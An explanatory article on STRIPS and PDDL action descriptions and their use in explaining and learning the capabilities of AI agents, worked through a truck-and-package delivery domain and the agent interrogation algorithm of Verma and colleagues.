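# STRIPS and PDDL as languages for explaining what an AI agent can do

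## How STRIPS and PDDL describe actions

STRIPS and PDDL are formal languages for describing actions. They come from automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program finds a sequence of actions that leads from a given situation to a desired one. The program needs a description of when the agent can take each action and what that action changes. The agent may be a robot, a video game character or a piece of software. STRIPS was originally the name of a planner, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, described in a technical note in 1970 and a published paper in 1971. The name later came to refer to the planner's simple action language. PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, appeared in 1998. It includes and extends STRIPS, and is the standard notation for planning problems.

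STRIPS and PDDL descriptions were first written for planning programs, but people can read them too, and researchers now use them to tell people what an AI agent can do. For example, in *Discovering and Learning Probabilistic Models of Black-Box AI Capabilities*, Bramblett, Karia and colleagues (2025) use PDDL-style descriptions to model the planning abilities of black-box systems, whose behaviour an outsider can test but whose inner workings are unavailable. The core of the notation is small enough to show with one truck and two packages.

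### States, actions and plans

Take a world with five objects: a truck t1, packages p1 and p2, and places l1 and l2. A predicate is a named property or relation that is true or false of objects. This world needs only two of them, at(x, l) for "x is at place l" and in(p, t) for "package p is in truck t". A predicate filled in with particular objects, such as at(t1, l1), is an atom, and a literal is either an atom or the negation of one. A state is the set of atoms that are true at a given moment. Suppose everything starts at l1:

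at(t1, l1), at(p1, l1), at(p2, l1)

By convention, the list includes every true fact, so leaving out in(p1, t1) means that p1 is not in the truck.

An action has a precondition, which says what must be true for the agent to carry it out, and effects, which come as a list of atoms to add and a list of atoms to delete. Write s for the current state and pre(a), add(a) and del(a) for the three lists belonging to action a. If the precondition contains only positive atoms, the agent can carry out a when every atom in pre(a) is also in s, and the next state is

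s′ = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a)

An action's deletions come before its additions, as *Handling ADL* also sets out for the STRIPS domains of the early planning competitions. The order matters when an action deletes and adds the same fact. For example, driving truck t1 from l1 to l1 deletes at(t1, l1) and then adds it back. If the additions came first, the truck would have no location after the action.

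A goal has the same form as a precondition. The goal at(p1, l2) holds in every state that contains that atom, wherever the truck and the other package are. A plan is a sequence of actions that ends in a state where the goal holds. Each action must be possible in the state left by the one before.

Under the formula, everything an action does not mention also stays as it was. Nilsson and Fikes (1970) adopted this rule in *STRIPS*, a technical note about the planner they were still building, to get around the frame problem, which is that stating what an action changes in ordinary logic does not imply that everything else stays the same. An earlier system by Green needed a separate axiom that objects keep their positions when the robot moves, and might have to prove after every move that a given box had not moved.

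### A delivery, step by step

The action load_truck comes from Logistics, a standard test domain in planning, and Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2019), in *Asking the Right Questions*, use it as their example of an action that a delivery agent might have. Chalmers University of Technology hosts a typed PDDL version of Logistics with essentially the same definition. A reduced domain, with a single kind of vehicle and no map of roads, looks like this:

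```
(define (domain delivery)
  (:requirements :strips :typing)
  (:types thing place - object
          package truck - thing)
  (:predicates (at ?x - thing ?l - place)
               (in ?p - package ?t - truck))

  (:action load_truck
    :parameters (?p - package ?t - truck ?l - place)
    :precondition (and (at ?t ?l) (at ?p ?l))
    :effect (and (in ?p ?t) (not (at ?p ?l))))

  (:action drive
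    :parameters (?t - truck ?from ?to - place)
    :precondition (at ?t ?from)
    :effect (and (not (at ?t ?from)) (at ?t ?to)))

  (:action unload_truck
    :parameters (?p - package ?t - truck ?l - place)
    :precondition (and (in ?p ?t) (at ?t ?l))
    :effect (and (at ?p ?l) (not (in ?p ?t)))))
```

Names that start with a question mark are variables, and the word after a hyphen gives the type of object that can fill them. PDDL has no separate delete list. Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998) explain in *PDDL*, the language's first manual, that an author deletes an atom by putting its negation among the effects. In English, load_truck means that if the truck and the package are at the same place, the agent can load the package, and afterwards the package is in the truck and no longer at that place.

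A second file holds the particular problem:

```
(define (problem one-delivery)
  (:domain delivery)
  (:objects p1 p2 - package t1 - truck l1 l2 - place)
  (:init (at t1 l1) (at p1 l1) (at p2 l1))
  (:goal (at p1 l2)))
```

*PDDL2.1* (Fox and Long, 2003) describes the split between domain and problem files as an early design decision. The same domain file can be used with any number of problem files, so the description of loading stays the same when the fleet changes. The plan for this problem has three steps.

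| Step | Facts true afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | at(t1, l1), at(p1, l1), at(p2, l1) |
| load_truck(p1, t1, l1) | at(t1, l1), in(p1, t1), at(p2, l1) |
| drive(t1, l1, l2) | at(t1, l2), in(p1, t1), at(p2, l1) |
| unload_truck(p1, t1, l2) | at(t1, l2), at(p1, l2), at(p2, l1) |

The second package stays at l1 throughout, without any action having to specify this. While the first package is in the truck, it has no "at" fact, only in(p1, t1), so the effects of drive don't need to include the cargo. If loaded packages kept their "at" facts, drive would have to update one for every package on board.

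Suppose the agent tries to load p1 again right after the first load. The action requires at(p1, l1), which the first load deleted, so the action is impossible and the plan stops. Verma and colleagues use this example, in which their agent would report that it could execute one step and that the truck was at l1 with the package inside when the plan failed. If the domain lacked the delete effect, p1 would be both in the truck and on the ground, and the second load would succeed.

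The definition of load_truck above is lifted, meaning it uses variables and covers every package, truck and place. Replacing the variables with particular objects gives a grounded action, such as load_truck(p1, t1, l1). The small problem has four grounded load actions (two packages, one truck, two places). A company with 100 packages, 10 trucks and 50 places would have 50,000 grounded load actions but still need only one lifted definition.

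### From STRIPS to the later versions of PDDL

In the original planner, described in *STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971), a state is a collection of first-order logic formulas rather than a list of atoms. It can therefore include general rules, such as that an object in one place is not also in another. A theorem prover checked whether a precondition or a goal followed from those formulas. Actions already had the familiar preconditions, deletions and additions. For example, push(k, m, n), in which a robot pushes object k from m to n, requires the robot and the object to be at m. It deletes those two facts and adds that both are at n.

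The general formulas made it harder to specify which facts an action removes. Suppose the state contains the fact that two boxes are next to each other, derived from their positions. Pushing one of them away has to remove that fact too, but whoever writes the push action cannot list every such consequence in advance. Fikes and Nilsson handled this by storing, with each derived fact, the position facts it depended on. The language that planning researchers now call STRIPS mostly avoids the problem by allowing only plain atoms. This simpler form lasted, and Fikes and Nilsson later wrote that planning research had for many years often built on the representation they developed for STRIPS.

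In plain STRIPS, an action's effects cannot depend on the situation. Pednault (1989), in *ADL*, proposed a more expressive language with conditional effects, which happen only if a further condition held beforehand. His well-known example, reproduced in the 1998 PDDL manual, is a briefcase that someone carries between home and the office. Objects in the briefcase keep their own "at" facts, so the action of moving it has a conditional effect for every object in the world, which puts the object at the destination if it was inside. The delivery domain avoided the need for such effects by deleting a package's location when it was loaded.

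A conditional effect and a precondition can look alike in English, but they describe different behaviour. In the manual's briefcase domain, the requirement about where an object must be to go into the briefcase is part of a conditional effect, not a precondition. If the object is at home and the briefcase is at the office, the action runs but changes nothing, whereas load_truck cannot start if the object and the truck are in different places. Someone who wants to know what an agent will do would presumably want to know which to expect.

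A committee under Drew McDermott wrote PDDL for a 1998 contest between planners, which needed its problems in one notation. The committee restricted the language to what it called the "physics" of a domain, meaning which predicates and actions there are and what the actions do. It left out advice to the planner about which action to try for which goal. Each domain also lists the features it uses, in the :requirements line shown in the code above, so that a planner that doesn't support conditional effects, for example, can skip the domains that need them. According to the Australian National University's *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL*, most planners support only the STRIPS part of the language or some small extension of it.

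Later competitions brought new versions of PDDL. The handling of numbers is one example of what earlier versions lacked. Fox and Long show a domain in which vehicles burn fuel, written without numbers. The fuel levels "full", "half" and "empty" are objects, and a relation called "next" links each level to the one below. A car starts in Paris with a full tank and has to reach Rome by way of Berlin. It arrives empty and can go no further, because no level comes after "empty". The file lists a route from Paris to Berlin but none from Berlin to Paris, so the car cannot drive back, even though most human readers would assume that it could.

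PDDL2.1, which Fox and Long wrote for the 2002 competition, added numeric quantities, actions that take time, and a way to specify what makes one plan better than another, such as lower energy use. ICAPS's *PDDL papers*, a reading list from the planning community's main conference, traces the later versions. PDDL2.2 (2004) added facts that become true at a set time whatever the agent does, and derived predicates, whose truth depends on other facts. Derived predicates also gave a new way to handle the old problem of neighbouring boxes. PDDL3.0 (2006) added preferences that a plan may violate for a penalty, and PDDL3.1 (2008) allowed functions that return an object, so an author can write "the location of p1" as a value.

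### What classical planning assumes

Plain STRIPS and most uses of PDDL are based on a simple state model, which *Introduction to AI Planning* (2024) defines as having five parts: a finite set of states S, an initial state s₀ in S, a set of goal states within S, a finite set of actions A, and a function δ: S × A → S that gives exactly one next state for each state and action. In the delivery example, eight atoms are possible, which makes 2⁸ = 256 sets of atoms. Only 18 of these can arise from the starting state, because the truck is in one of two places and each package is at l1, at l2 or in the truck. The other 238 include impossible situations, such as a truck in two places at once. No rule in the file forbids them, but the actions never lead to them from a sensible starting state.

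Nau, in *Lecture slides for Acting, Planning, and Learning*, lists the assumptions of classical planning. The world is finite and changes only when the single agent acts. Each action has one certain outcome, actions happen one at a time, and the model does not represent how long they take. The agent can see the whole state. For load_truck, this means the package never slips, no colleague takes it off the loading dock first, and the agent knows where it is. Nau adds that most real environments don't meet these assumptions, so predictions will sometimes be wrong, but that this is tolerable if the errors are rare and do little harm.

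Extensions relax the assumptions one by one. PPDDL, a 2004 version of PDDL, lets an action have several possible outcomes, each with a probability. Planners for agents that cannot see everything use belief states. A belief state is the set of states the agent considers possible, or a probability distribution over them.

### Vocabulary, abstraction and capabilities

So far at(p1, l1) has been either true or false, but a real agent rarely stores its world as true-or-false facts. A robot's simulator holds coordinates and a game holds pixels, so something has to connect them to the predicates. In *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents*, Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2021) start from a vocabulary, the set of predicates that the user understands, and give each predicate a test that runs on the detailed state and returns true or false. Together the tests form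 an abstraction function, which turns a detailed state into the list of vocabulary facts that hold in it. Many detailed states usually produce the same list, since a package can shift ten centimetres and still be "at l1".

The same paper notes that these tests can be inaccurate. In its simulator of toy blocks, on(a, b) is true when a and b have the same horizontal coordinates and a is higher. If c sits between a and b in a tower, on(a, b) is still true, though most people would say that a is on c. Any description that uses "on" will contain the same error.

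The 2021 paper also separates primitive actions from capabilities. Primitive actions are the basic choices open to an agent, such as the keystrokes that control a game character. A capability is a result, such as defeating a monster, that the agent can bring about by its own planning or learned behaviour, usually through many primitive actions. A software update can change an agent's capabilities without changing the keystrokes. In 1971, Fikes and Nilsson made a related distinction between an operator, which exists only in the planner's model, and the routine that makes the robot move. The action load_truck is primitive for an agent that accepts "load" as a command, but it would be a capability for a robot arm that takes motor commands.

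Actions and capabilities are written in the same form, with a precondition and effects, and in both cases any atom that the effects leave out keeps its truth value. For a capability, this is a fairly strong claim about behaviour. A robot arm may make hundreds of small movements to get a package into a truck, but every other fact that the vocabulary can express must be unchanged at the end. The claim doesn't cover anything outside the vocabulary, so if no predicate mentions the battery, the arm can drain it on every load and the description will still be correct.

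## Why preconditions and effects suit a description of capabilities

Researchers give several reasons for describing agents by preconditions and effects. The descriptions are easy to translate into English, and they resemble the way people explain one another's actions. A reader can combine them to predict the result of a sequence of actions that nobody has tried, a tester can check them, and planning programs can use the same text. Some of these reasons have much better evidence than others.

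### Reading a description as a sentence

Verma and colleagues chose a STRIPS-like form because, with a vocabulary the user knows, it can be read as "if X holds, the agent can bring about Y". Their example comes from a video game like *The Legend of Zelda*, in which the player's character has to defeat a monster. The description says roughly that if the monster is alive, in cell 2 and next to the player, the player can reach a state where the monster is no longer alive and cell 2 is empty. Most people would say that you can beat the monster when you are next to it. The longer version is clumsy, but a program can produce it from a template without selecting which details to omit.

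Translating a precondition into English loses some of its meaning. In planning, the agent can carry out load_truck when the truck and the package are in the same place, and cannot when they aren't. An English "if" covers only the first half, so a reader might wonder whether the agent can also load from a distance. The translation would also need "only if", which would apply just to this action, since another action could have the same effect under different conditions. The word "can" also needs care, because a capability description covers what the agent is able to bring about, not whether it will try.

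### What the psychology supports

Verma and colleagues add that research has shown that people find such representations intuitive when trying to understand the deliberate behaviour of others. They cite a 2004 book by the psychologist Bertram Malle and a 2019 survey by the computer scientist Tim Miller. Miller's survey, first posted as *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), supports part of the claim. It describes an everyday model of action made up of the circumstances in which someone can carry out an action, the action itself and its effects. This model is very close to STRIPS, and Miller notes its similarity to planning models.

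Malle's theory mainly concerns how people explain why someone did something. For intentional behaviour, it distinguishes reasons (the person's beliefs and desires), the background to those reasons (such as personality or culture), and enabling factors (such as a skill or circumstance that allowed the action to succeed). Preconditions correspond to enabling factors, which are usually not what people want to hear about. Miller reviews a study by Leddo and colleagues in which participants rated explanations of the sentence "Fred went to the restaurant". They preferred Fred's hunger to his having money in his pocket, although a STRIPS description of going to a restaurant would include the money but not the hunger.

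McClure and Hilton found that people gave preconditions more weight when explaining an obstructed action, as when Fred wants a coffee but can't afford one. A user who asks what an agent can do, or why it stopped, is likewise asking what an action requires, so preconditions and effects suit those questions better than "why did it do that?". But the participants in these experiments were judging English sentences about people. The results make it plausible that users would understand a list of preconditions and effects for a machine, but are not evidence that they do, so Verma and colleagues ran their own user study with the Zelda-like game.

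The survey also reports that people explain an event by picking out one or two causes, usually abnormal ones, which counts against long lists of conditions. Faulty seals seem a better explanation of the Challenger shuttle's explosion than oxygen in the atmosphere, although the explosion needed both. A precondition would list the seals and the oxygen together without showing which one tends to vary. This hardly matters for load_truck, which has two conditions, but for a capability with fifteen, a user would probably want the unusual ones first.

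### Predicting sequences that nobody has tried

A robot with ten skills has a hundred billion possible sequences of eleven steps, too many to test. If each skill has a description, a reader or a program can work through any sequence without running it. Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2018) prove in *From Skills to Symbols* that descriptions of what each skill requires and what it leads to are necessary and sufficient for this.

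In their framework, a skill is a control program with a set of detailed states in which the robot can start it, the initiation set I, and a rule for when it stops. Suppose the robot is somewhere in a set of states Z and is supposed to run skill o₁ and then o₂. It is certain to be able to start o₁ exactly when every state in Z belongs to I(o₁). Now let Z₁ be the set of all states the robot might be in after running o₁ from anywhere in Z, which the paper calls the image of Z. The robot is certain to be able to start o₂ exactly when every state in Z₁ belongs to I(o₂). For a plan of n steps, with Z₀ = Z, the same reasoning gives

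Zⱼ = image(Zⱼ₋₁, oⱼ), and the plan is feasible if and only if Zⱼ₋₁ ⊆ I(oⱼ) for every j from 1 to n

Konidaris and colleagues treat the goal as one more skill, which the robot can start only in a goal state, so the same test also shows whether the plan succeeds. Because a plan passes the test if and only if it is feasible, initiation sets and images are enough to decide whether any plan is feasible, and any other correct test must make the same distinctions, even if it names them differently.

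The proof does not guarantee that the images are simple. A skill that took every starting state to its own unrelated end state would have no short description. STRIPS works well for skills that set some features of the world to values that barely depend on the starting state and leave the other features unchanged. The image is then easy to compute by erasing what is known about the features the skill changes, keeping the rest, and adding the skill's effect. This is the STRIPS rule of deletions followed by additions, applied to sets of detailed states.

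Small departures from this pattern don't matter if they never affect which skill can come next. In one of the paper's simulated domains, a hand that moves to a button stops slightly to one side or the other depending on where it came from, but it can press the button either way. A skill such as "walk through the door you are facing" is harder because the result depends on the door. Konidaris and colleagues would split it into a separate skill for each door.

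### A robot with symbols that have no names

Konidaris and colleagues then had a real robot learn its own descriptions. The robot had two arms and a depth camera, and worked in a room with a cupboard, a cooler, one bottle and a light switch. The researchers gave it ten skills, such as driving to the cooler, opening the cupboard and picking up the bottle, but did not program some constraints into those skills. The robot couldn't open or close anything while holding the bottle. The open cupboard door blocked the switch, and when the light inside the cupboard was on, it was too bright for the robot to find the bottle there.

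The system learned twelve action descriptions in PPDDL from 167 skill executions, which the researchers chose by hand to cover the possibilities evenly. An ordinary planner then took five milliseconds to find a plan for moving the bottle from the cooler to the cupboard. The robot opened the cooler but left the bottle inside, drove to the cupboard, switched off the light, opened the cupboard, and then went back for the bottle. It had to open the cupboard before picking up the bottle because opening the door takes both grippers. The plan takes eleven steps if the robot closes both containers at the end.

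The preconditions that the robot learned for picking up the bottle at the cupboard are that symbol1, symbol3, symbol5, symbol6 and symbol11 are all true. About 94% of the time, the action then makes symbol2 true and symbol3 false. Otherwise nothing changes. The planner needs only this and the cost of the action. To understand the description, a person also needs the pictures that the researchers generated for each symbol. From these, the researchers worked out that symbol1 means the robot is at the cupboard, symbol5 that the cupboard is open, and symbol6 that the switch is in the position that turns the light off.

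Even with English names, the last condition is odd, because symbol11 means that there is no bottle in the cooler. The learned vocabulary has no symbol for a bottle in the cupboard. The room has only one bottle, which is always in the cooler, in the cupboard or in the robot's hand, so the system could infer that it was in the cupboard by ruling out the other two places. This inference is fine for planning in this room, but it would puzzle a reader, and it would be wrong as soon as someone brought in a second bottle. *Learning Portable Representations* describes these symbols' dependence on a single task as a major shortcoming of the framework.

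The learned probabilities have a similar problem, because accurate and mistaken ones look equally trustworthy. According to one description, opening the cooler fails about 8% of the time, which is accurate, since the lid bounced shut in one of thirteen attempts. According to another, driving to the cupboard has a 4% chance of flipping the light switch. That never happened, and the number comes from an error in compressing the camera data.

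So a vocabulary can be sufficient for planning and still be unreadable. The proof also implies that a readable vocabulary can be insufficient, which is probably a more serious problem for anyone explaining an agent to users. If a user's vocabulary has words for the bottle, the cupboard and the robot's hand but none for the light, it can't express a correct precondition for taking the bottle from the cupboard. The agent's skills determine which distinctions matter, and people may not have words for those distinctions. Konidaris and colleagues give the example of a robot in a room with two possible sets of navigation skills. The robot needs symbols for walls if its skills take it to the middle of each wall, but symbols for corners if they make it follow the walls until it reaches a corner or a door.

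Predictions also become less reliable as sequences get longer. If each of eleven steps independently succeeds 95% of the time, the whole sequence succeeds only about 57% of the time. Some conditions cannot be described briefly. For example, whether an arm can reach an object on a crowded shelf depends on the exact position of everything around it, and Konidaris and colleagues expect that planners will have to approximate this condition.

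### Testing the claims, and giving them to a program

Each precondition and effect in a description is a claim that can be tested separately. To find out whether load_truck requires the package to be beside the truck, a tester can put the package somewhere else, keep everything else the same and ask the agent to load it. If the agent succeeds, the precondition is wrong. To check the delete effect, the tester can let the agent load the package and see whether it is still at the depot. In the notation that Verma and colleagues use, a precondition can require a given fact to be true, require it to be false or ignore it, and an effect can make the fact true, make it false or leave it unchanged. The tester therefore knows in advance which rival descriptions a test has to distinguish. It would be much harder to design an experiment to refute the claim that an agent is "good at logistics".

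If an agent's actions always have the same result, a single contrary observation refutes a claim about them, but successes can't prove the claim for every state, however many there are. Learning programs get around this by assuming that some description in the chosen vocabulary fits the agent. When results are probabilistic, even a failure is weak evidence, since one bounced lid in thirteen attempts is compatible with a fairly wide range of failure rates.

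A description must also identify the agent it describes. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) argue that evaluators should specify the system and version they tested, along with test conditions such as the system's settings and available tools. Predicates about trucks and packages cannot express any of this, so a capability model needs a label with the version and settings it applies to.

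In the bottle experiment, the researchers could use an existing planner without adapting it because the description was machine-readable. A verification program can check the same description for problems. In the small delivery domain, it could check all 18 reachable states to confirm that no package is ever in the truck and on the ground at the same time. This would establish a fact about the description, which would apply to the agent only as far as the description is correct.

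In 2004, the developers of OWL-S submitted it to the World Wide Web Consortium as a language for describing web services. It already let a provider advertise a service by its inputs, outputs, preconditions and effects. A bookshop's service might take a card number as input and return a receipt as output. Its precondition would be that the card is valid, and its effects that the shop charges the card and sends the book. Other programs could then find suitable services and chain them together. Users of OWL-S have to trust the provider's description, whereas someone who learns a description by testing a black-box agent does not.

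### Benchmark scores and ability profiles

Evaluators of language models mostly report the percentage of benchmark questions a model gets right, rather than the preconditions and effects of its capabilities. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, point out that this percentage reveals little about any single task. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on a well-known mathematics competition, but that figure gives the same estimate for the easiest question as for the hardest.

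Zhou and colleagues propose ability profiles instead. They defined 18 scales for the demands that a question can make, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of a field, and had a language model rate 16,108 benchmark questions on every scale. From the answers of 15 language models, they estimated how high a demand each model could handle. In their example, a system has abilities of (1, 2, 4, 2) and a task has demands of (0, 4, 1, 0). They predict that the system will fail because the second demand is 4 and its second ability is only 2. To make actual predictions, they trained a program on the demand ratings, and it did better than programs that used the text of the questions, especially on kinds of task that were not in its training data.

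Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, give the example of a high jumper. If you know that she can clear two metres, you can predict that she will fail at three, but knowing that she has cleared 85% of her attempts is little help. They profiled six AI systems and asked 410 employees how important different cognitive capabilities were for their work. Importance is easier to ask about than difficulty, but the resulting suitability scores don't measure whether a system reaches the level that a task demands. Prunty and colleagues recommend using the scores to choose what to pilot, not as a substitute for a pilot.

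A profile is also a kind of conditional statement: if none of a task's demands exceeds the matching ability, the system should succeed. Unlike the description of load_truck, this statement applies to every task, so a profile can be used to compare systems and to cover work for which nobody has written predicates, such as answering a chemistry question or summarising a contract.

But an ability profile doesn't describe the state of the world after the agent has acted. Nobody could learn from a reasoning score that a robot has to open the cupboard before it picks up the bottle, or that a loaded package is no longer at the depot. Ability profiles and preconditions also lead to different remedies when a task fails. A low ability suggests using another system or an easier task, while an unmet precondition identifies something the user might be able to change, for instance by switching off a light.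 Prunty and colleagues argue that a weaker system with systematic failures is easier to deploy than a more accurate one that fails unpredictably. Preconditions seem a good way to write down systematic failures, if the vocabulary can express their causes.

### Names that suggest too much

Drew McDermott, who later led the committee that wrote PDDL, raised the main objection to readable descriptions long before anyone used them to explain what an AI agent can do. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, a satirical paper about bad habits in AI research, McDermott (1976) called one of these habits "wishful mnemonics". A programmer names part of a program UNDERSTAND or GOAL, and then both readers and the programmer assume that it does what the name suggests. McDermott recommended using a meaningless name such as G0034, to see whether anyone would still be convinced that it does.

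The same experiment works on load_truck:

A1(x, y, z) requires R1(y, z) and R1(x, z); it adds R2(x, y) and deletes R1(x, z)

A planner finds the same three-step delivery plan when the rest of the file is renamed in the same way. If a reader assumes that the agent puts the package in the right way up and secures it for the journey, those assumptions come from the English word "load", not from the formalism. People readily make such additions. In a 1944 experiment by Heider and Simmel, recounted in Miller's survey, participants watched two triangles and a circle move around a screen and described them as having intentions, emotions and personalities. People can infer more from a word like "defeat" than from a triangle.

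Verma and colleagues can reply that each of their predicates has a test. The predicate at(p1, l1) means whatever its test measures, and anyone who doubts a description can run the test. This largely answers McDermott, because a false claim about where a package is will show up in an experiment, whereas the name UNDERSTAND had no test. The rubrics for Zhou and colleagues' ability scales serve a similar purpose for names such as "mind modelling and social cognition", though applying a rubric takes more judgement than comparing coordinates.

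The reply helps testers more than ordinary readers, who see the word but not the test. The bottle robot shows how much a word's meaning can differ from what its test checks. Konidaris and colleagues interpret symbol2 as the robot holding an object, but the system learned a position of the arms, which the robot keeps raised when it is carrying something. The data describing the robot's body contained its location and the angles of its arm joints, but no reading from the gripper. If the bottle slipped out on the way to the cupboard, symbol2 would presumably still pass its test, and a user who had read "holding the bottle" would be misled. One way to reduce this mismatch is to learn the test for a concept from the user's own examples.

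The name of a capability has no test. Verma and colleagues say that their learned description intuitively captures "defeat Ganon", after the monster in the game, but the description lists only the facts that hold before and after. If the test for "alive" checked only whether the monster was on the screen, a capability that made it run away would have the same description.

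## Learning a delivery agent's action model by asking questions

So far, we have written the delivery domain by hand. A person who wants a robot to deliver groceries usually has no such file, and the robot's software may be unavailable, hard to read or different from its original specification because the robot has kept learning. *Asking the Right Questions* (Verma and colleagues) presents the agent interrogation algorithm, which works out the missing descriptions by giving the agent short tasks in a simulator and comparing the results with what rival descriptions predict. *Data Efficient Paradigms for Personalized Assessment of Black-Box Taskable AI Systems* (Verma, 2024) lists this algorithm as the first of four versions. The later three deal with agents that change, capabilities made up of many actions, and actions with uncertain results.

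### How many descriptions are possible

For one fact and one action, the precondition can require the fact to be true, require it to be false, or ignore it, and the effect can make the fact true, make it false, or leave it unchanged. That gives nine combinations, but two are redundant, which leaves seven. An action that requires a fact to be true and then makes it true has the same result as one that requires it to be true and leaves it unchanged, and the same holds for false.

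An agent with two actions and five facts has ten action-fact pairs, so there are 7¹⁰ = 282,475,249 possible models, too many to test one by one. Each further pair multiplies the number by seven. A tester also cannot rely on asking the agent for its actions' preconditions, because an agent that only runs commands in a simulator may have no record of them.

### Finding a question that separates two descriptions

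The algorithm needs three inputs. The user supplies a vocabulary and a test for each predicate in it. The agent's instruction set supplies the names of the actions and their parameters, such as load_truck(p, t, l). The third input is a simulator that can start the agent from a chosen state. The agent doesn't have to know the user's vocabulary or anything about PDDL.

A query consists of a starting state and a plan. The response is the number of steps the agent carried out and the state it ended in. The agent's report after failing to load p1 a second time was one such response.

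The algorithm starts with an empty model and fills in one slot at a time. Each slot is for one predicate in either the precondition or the effects of one action. To fill the slot for at(p, l) in the precondition of load_truck, for example, the algorithm makes three candidate models that differ only in that slot. The first requires the package to be at the place, the second requires it not to be there, and the third allows either. The algorithm then takes the candidates in pairs and looks for a distinguishing query, a test for which the two predict different results. Trying to load a package that is somewhere else distinguishes the first candidate, which predicts failure, from the third, which predicts success. The algorithm fills the slots for effects in the same way.

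An ordinary planner finds these tests. The algorithm gives it a planning problem with two copies of every fact, one for each candidate. An action is available if at least one candidate allows it. If both do, each candidate's effects change its own copy of the facts. If only one does, the action makes a marker fact true. The goal is to make the marker true or the two copies differ, so every solution is a plan on which the candidates disagree. Because the candidates differ in a single slot, the plan always ends with the action that slot belongs to, and any earlier steps only set up the situation. In the experiments, the longest plan had three actions.

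The agent then runs the plan, and the algorithm discards any candidate whose prediction was wrong. It never has to write out most of the models it discards, because an abstract model, which has unfilled slots, stands for every complete model that agrees with it on the filled ones. If an abstract model has a wrong entry, all of its refinements have it too. In the example with 282 million models, suppose a test shows that an action does not require a certain fact to be false. Two of the seven combinations for that action and fact include this requirement, so this one answer removes two sevenths of the models, or about 81 million.

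### When the agent cannot carry out the query

If the agent fails to load a package that is away from the truck, a person would probably conclude that the package has to be beside the truck. The algorithm can't conclude this yet, because any of the conditions that its abstract model still leaves out could have caused the failure.

Verma and colleagues show the problem with two candidates for load_truck. Both require only that the truck is at the place, but one puts the package in the truck and the other has no effect. The obvious test, putting the truck at l1 and loading, may not distinguish them. Neither candidate mentions the package's location, so the starting state may not include it, and then the real agent cannot load. Under both candidates the action should have run, so the failure gives no reason to prefer one of them.

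The algorithm then sets that slot aside and investigates the action that failed. It searches a collection of states for one where the agent can carry out the action and which contains every fact that was true at the point of failure, plus some others. If a fact is false in this state, the action does not require it to be true. The algorithm then tests the additional facts one at a time to find which ones the action requires. In the loading example, the action requires at(p1, l1), so the failed query still settles part of the precondition.

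### What the theorems promise

Verma and colleagues prove that the planner's problem has a solution exactly when a distinguishing query exists, and that the algorithm never discards a correct model. The algorithm therefore always stops, and every model it returns is functionally equivalent to the agent's own. This is true regardless of the order in which it fills the slots.

The method may return more than one model. For instance, load_truck could have the extra precondition that the package is not already in the truck. The action already requires the package to be on the ground, and a package on the ground is never also in the truck in any of the 18 states that the delivery world can reach. Models with and without the extra precondition therefore predict the agent equally well, and no test from those states can distinguish them.

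The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The agent must behave like a STRIPS-style model that the user's vocabulary can express, with a plain list of conditions for each action. It must not change during the questioning, each action must always have the same result in the same state, and the whole state must be visible. The simulator must also be correct, since any bug in it will end up in the description. One contrary result is enough to discard a candidate description, so a package that slipped once during testing could permanently eliminate the correct one.

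### Results on planning benchmarks

Verma and colleagues ran the algorithm on ten domains from the International Planning Competition. For each domain, they gave the agent one of the competition's models and hid it from the algorithm, which recovered the model correctly. They collected the starting states, at most 60 per domain, by letting the agent act at random.

| Domain | Predicates, filled in with action parameters | Actions | Queries | Average time per query |
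|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 5 | 3 | 17 | 18 ms |
| Blocksworld | 9 | 4 | 48 | 8.4 ms |
| Logistics | 18 | 6 | 68 | 24.4 ms |
| Termes | 22 | 7 | 134 | 17 ms |
| Rovers | 82 | 9 | 370 | 5.1 ms |
| Freecell | 100 | 10 | 535 | 2.24 s |

The full Logistics domain, which includes load_truck, took less than two seconds in total, while Freecell, a card game, took about 20 minutes. The number of queries stays close to the number of slots. *Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents* (Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava, 2022) lists 20 slots for Gripper, 52 for Blocksworld, 134 for Termes and 402 for Rovers. Gripper's 20 slots make it as large as the example with 282 million models, and the algorithm needed 17 queries for it.

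Because the hidden agents were PDDL models, the main assumption of the theorems was true by construction. The experiments are good evidence that the search works and is practical to run. They can't show whether any STRIPS model describes the behavior of a real delivery robot, which might have a weight limit that no predicate represents or a gripper that sometimes slips.

The action names also gave the learner more information than a real robot's commands might. Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner (2026) point out in *Learning Lifted Action Models from Traces with Minimal Information* that the parameters of STRIPS actions often presume knowledge of the model that a program is supposed to learn. In the usual blocks domain, for example, the action for lifting one block off another has to name the block underneath, although that information isn't needed to choose the action. Similarly, the learner can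 see from load_truck(p, t, l) that loading involves a truck and a place. If the robot's only command were "load the package", the learner would have to find that out.

Verma and colleagues also tested agents that report their state as a picture. They used two small games, Sokoban and Doors, from a library that builds simulators from PDDL files, and wrote an image classifier by hand for each predicate. The algorithm found the correct model for both games, with an average of 201 queries for Sokoban and 252 for Doors. The number for Doors is surprisingly high, since the game has only two actions and ten filled-in predicates, which makes at most 40 slots. Perhaps the agent often couldn't carry out the queries, so the algorithm had to check many facts one at a time.

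The experiment shows that the method doesn't need an agent that reports facts, provided someone can write reliable tests for the pictures. Such tests are easy to write for a simple game but much harder for a warehouse camera, and Verma and colleagues leave noisy classifiers to future work. *Learning Lifted Action Models from Unsupervised Visual Traces* (2026) describes a system that tries to learn the tests too, along with a readable action model, from sequences of images that don't come with a record of the actions taken. A neural network predicts the facts in each image, and an optimisation program corrects some of the predictions so that they fit the logic of planning.

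### Learning by watching

Most programs that learn action models are passive, working from records of what an agent has already done without influencing what it does next. *Learning STRIPS Action Models with Classical Planning* (Aineto, Jiménez and Onaindia, 2018) explains that the basic method is simple if the records show the full state before and after every action. An action's effects are the facts that change, and its preconditions are the facts that were true every time the agent carried it out.

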